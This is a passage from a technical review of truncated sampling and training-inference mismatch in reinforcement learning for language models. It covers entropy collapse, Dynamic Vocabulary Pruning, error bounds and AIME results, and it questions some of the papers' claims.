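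In shorter runs, Wang and colleagues compared how entropy changed under the two treatments of cut-off answers. Using probability ratios left 98% of the difference, as expected when the kept tokens hold about 99% of the probability, while rescaling over the kept tokens eliminated it. Wang and colleagues also cite a test by contributors to Hugging Face's TRL training software, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with an entropy of 3.63 with truncated sampling and ratios, 0.69 without truncation, and 0.54 with truncation and rescaling. Each figure comes from a single run.

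A toy model in the paper explains how a small mismatch can grow into a collapse. It has k likely tokens with equal logits and many unlikely ones with equal, lower logits, and the sampler uses top-k. Let x be the probability that truncation discards. Under a constant negative advantage,

rate of growth of x = constant · x² · (1 − x)

With a negative advantage, the tail grows about 72 times as fast when x is 30% as when it is 3%. A positive advantage makes the tail shrink instead, but ever more slowly, and it never disappears.

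Nucleus sampling limits this feedback because it can never discard more than 1 − p of the probability mass. In another set of runs with the length-adjusted advantages, entropy peaked at 4.5 to 7.3 with top-k and top-p together, but only 1.4 to 1.7 with top-p alone. Adjusting the advantages for length therefore did not prevent the collapse under truncated sampling, but only delayed it.

Wang and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model for ten steps, with four runs per method. Its accuracy started at 78.7%. It fell to 75.3% with uncorrected truncation, but rose to 84.2% with rescaling and 84.0% without truncation. On the 2024 AIME, the final scores were 36.9%, 50.0% and 49.6%, respectively. The starting model had already gone through 20 steps of uncorrected training, so part of the improvement may be recovery from earlier damage.

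Correcting for truncation thus made a large difference, but truncation itself brought no measurable gain in accuracy. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, 46 of the 55 reports and recipes that disclosed their settings used no truncation and a matching temperature, 2 used truncation with a correction, and 7 left a mismatch uncorrected. Most reports on large models omitted the sampling settings used in training.

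### Truncation and exploration

Reinforcement learning can reward only approaches that the model samples. Suppose a useful approach to a problem starts with a token that has a probability of 1%. Microsoft AI draws 128 samples per problem. With that many samples and no truncation, there is a 72% chance that at least one takes this approach. If truncation removes the token, no sample will take the approach, so training cannot reward it.

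Microsoft AI reports that a larger p improves exploration but also increases the overhead of sending masks from the sampler to the trainer. It chose p = 0.97 as a compromise and gives no measurements of how much this reduced exploration.

Uncorrected drift can reduce exploration further by sharpening the distribution among the remaining tokens. This happened in the 2B runs that left out cut-off answers, where entropy fell to 0.07. Their average accuracy was about four points lower than that of the runs with rescaling. But individual runs ranged from 61% to 69%, so this is weak evidence that the loss of variety hurt the model.

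A mask avoids this drift, but it also keeps training from removing the tail. Training doesn't directly raise or lower the logits of cut tokens, which change only because the network shares its weights across contexts. A model trained this way learns to choose well among the kept tokens, but may still need truncation when people use it. Wang and colleagues evaluated all their 9B models with truncated sampling, so their results don't show how the models would perform without it.

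### Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) also mask tokens during training in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, but they do so to limit numerical errors. The generating program and the trainer can compute different probabilities from the same weights because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. At most positions in a sentence, the two programs gave nearly the same probabilities, but at one position the trainer gave a colon with a line break the highest probability, 56%, while the generator ranked another token first.

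Li and colleagues derive a bound on this error in three steps:

1. Suppose that the generator's logit for each token k equals the trainer's plus an error e(k), which is never larger than ε in either direction.
2. For small errors, the log-probability of token a then changes by (1 − p(a)) · e(a), minus the sum of p(k) · e(k) over all other tokens.
3. The worst case is an error of ε for a and −ε for every other token. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p(a), so the total change is at most 2ε · (1 − p(a)).

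If ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 99% and almost 0.02 for a very rare one. They also show that the error tends to go in one direction for rare tokens that the sampler draws. The generator is more likely to draw a token whose probability it overestimates, so the trainer tends to give sampled tail tokens a lower probability than the generator does. These errors add up over a long answer.

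Their remedy is to exclude the extreme tail from both programs with a very lenient min-p rule. A token stays in the "safe set" if its probability is at least exp(−13), or about 2.3 millionths, of the top token's. Equivalently, its logit must be within 13 of the top token's. An ordinary min-p setting of 0.1 is about 44,000 times stricter. The lenient rule would still remove a tail of 50,000 tokens with a probability of one in five million each, provided one token had nearly all the remaining probability.

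The training objective changes accordingly. The model maximises the expected reward under the truncated distribution instead of the full one. Write Z for the total probability of the safe set before rescaling. The gradient of a token's log-probability becomes

gradient of its logit − average gradient of the logits in the safe set

with the average weighted by the truncated probabilities. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, drawing b with an advantage of 1 would ordinarily push the three logits by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. If c were outside the safe set, the pushes would be −0.667, +0.667 and 0.

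Each program computes its own safe set, so the two sets can differ on tokens near the threshold. If the generator draws a token that the trainer has excluded, the ratio is zero and the answer has no effect on the update.

### Does the error bound justify the threshold?

The bound shows that very likely tokens have small errors, but it is nearly the same for moderately unlikely tokens and for the extreme tail. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.018 for a token with a probability of 10% and 0.020 for one with a probability of one in a million. Li and colleagues describe the errors in the tail as unbounded, which contradicts their own result.

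The pruned tokens are also rarely sampled. If they hold 0.001% of the probability at each step, an answer of 16,384 tokens has only a 15% chance of containing one. Under the paper's assumptions, removing them should make little difference to a healthy model. The method may help because real errors in the tail are larger than the paper assumes, or because pruning matters once a failing run starts to enlarge the tail.

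In the later paper *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Killian (2026) keeps the tail tokens but limits their influence. Killian found that the difference between the two programs in a token's log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) has about the same distribution whatever the token's probability. The same difference in log-odds produces a larger difference in log-probability for unlikely tokens, so Killian caps the probability ratio more strictly for tokens about which the model is confident and allows larger corrections for unlikely ones.

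### The test on AIME problems

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They measured accuracy on the 2025 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Without a correction, the generator's and trainer's distributions soon moved far apart and training collapsed. Capping the probability ratios did not solve the problem, but pruning kept the difference between the two distributions stable.

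The best result came from combining pruning with masked importance sampling, which discards samples whose ratios are too extreme. It beat the uncorrected baseline's peak score by 26.55%. The paper shows the scores only in a graph and does not say whether the 26.55% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. Because the baseline used neither correction, the gain cannot be attributed to pruning alone.

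The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Li and colleagues call exp(−13) the best balance between stability and bias, but publish no results for other thresholds. For every method, including the baseline, they also discarded any answer in which a token's ratio was below one in 10,000, so the baseline collapsed despite some protection against extreme mismatches.

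Pruning changes the objective, and Li and colleagues limit the resulting bias with

difference in expected reward ≤ largest reward · answer length · (1 − smallest Z)

The last factor is the largest share of probability that pruning removes at any step. With rewards of 0 or 1, the expected reward is the success rate, which cannot change by more than 1. For answers of 16,384 tokens, a removed share of 0.001% limits the change in success rate to 0.16, but a share of 0.01% gives a limit of 1.64, which is too large to rule out any possible change.

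Li and colleagues say that Z is effectively 1 in nearly all contexts, but the formula depends on the context where Z is lowest. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the tokens just below the threshold could in principle hold a quarter of the probability. An earlier line of their proof instead uses the average share of probability removed along an answer. If that average were one in a million, the success rate could change by at most 1.6 percentage points.

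The bound also counts every change as harmful, but removing nonsense tokens could raise the success rate. If people later use the model with the same min-p filter, there is no bias, because training maximised the reward under the same distribution they sample from. Li and colleagues tested only numerical stability and correct answers, so their results don't show whether pruning brings a model's text closer to human writing.
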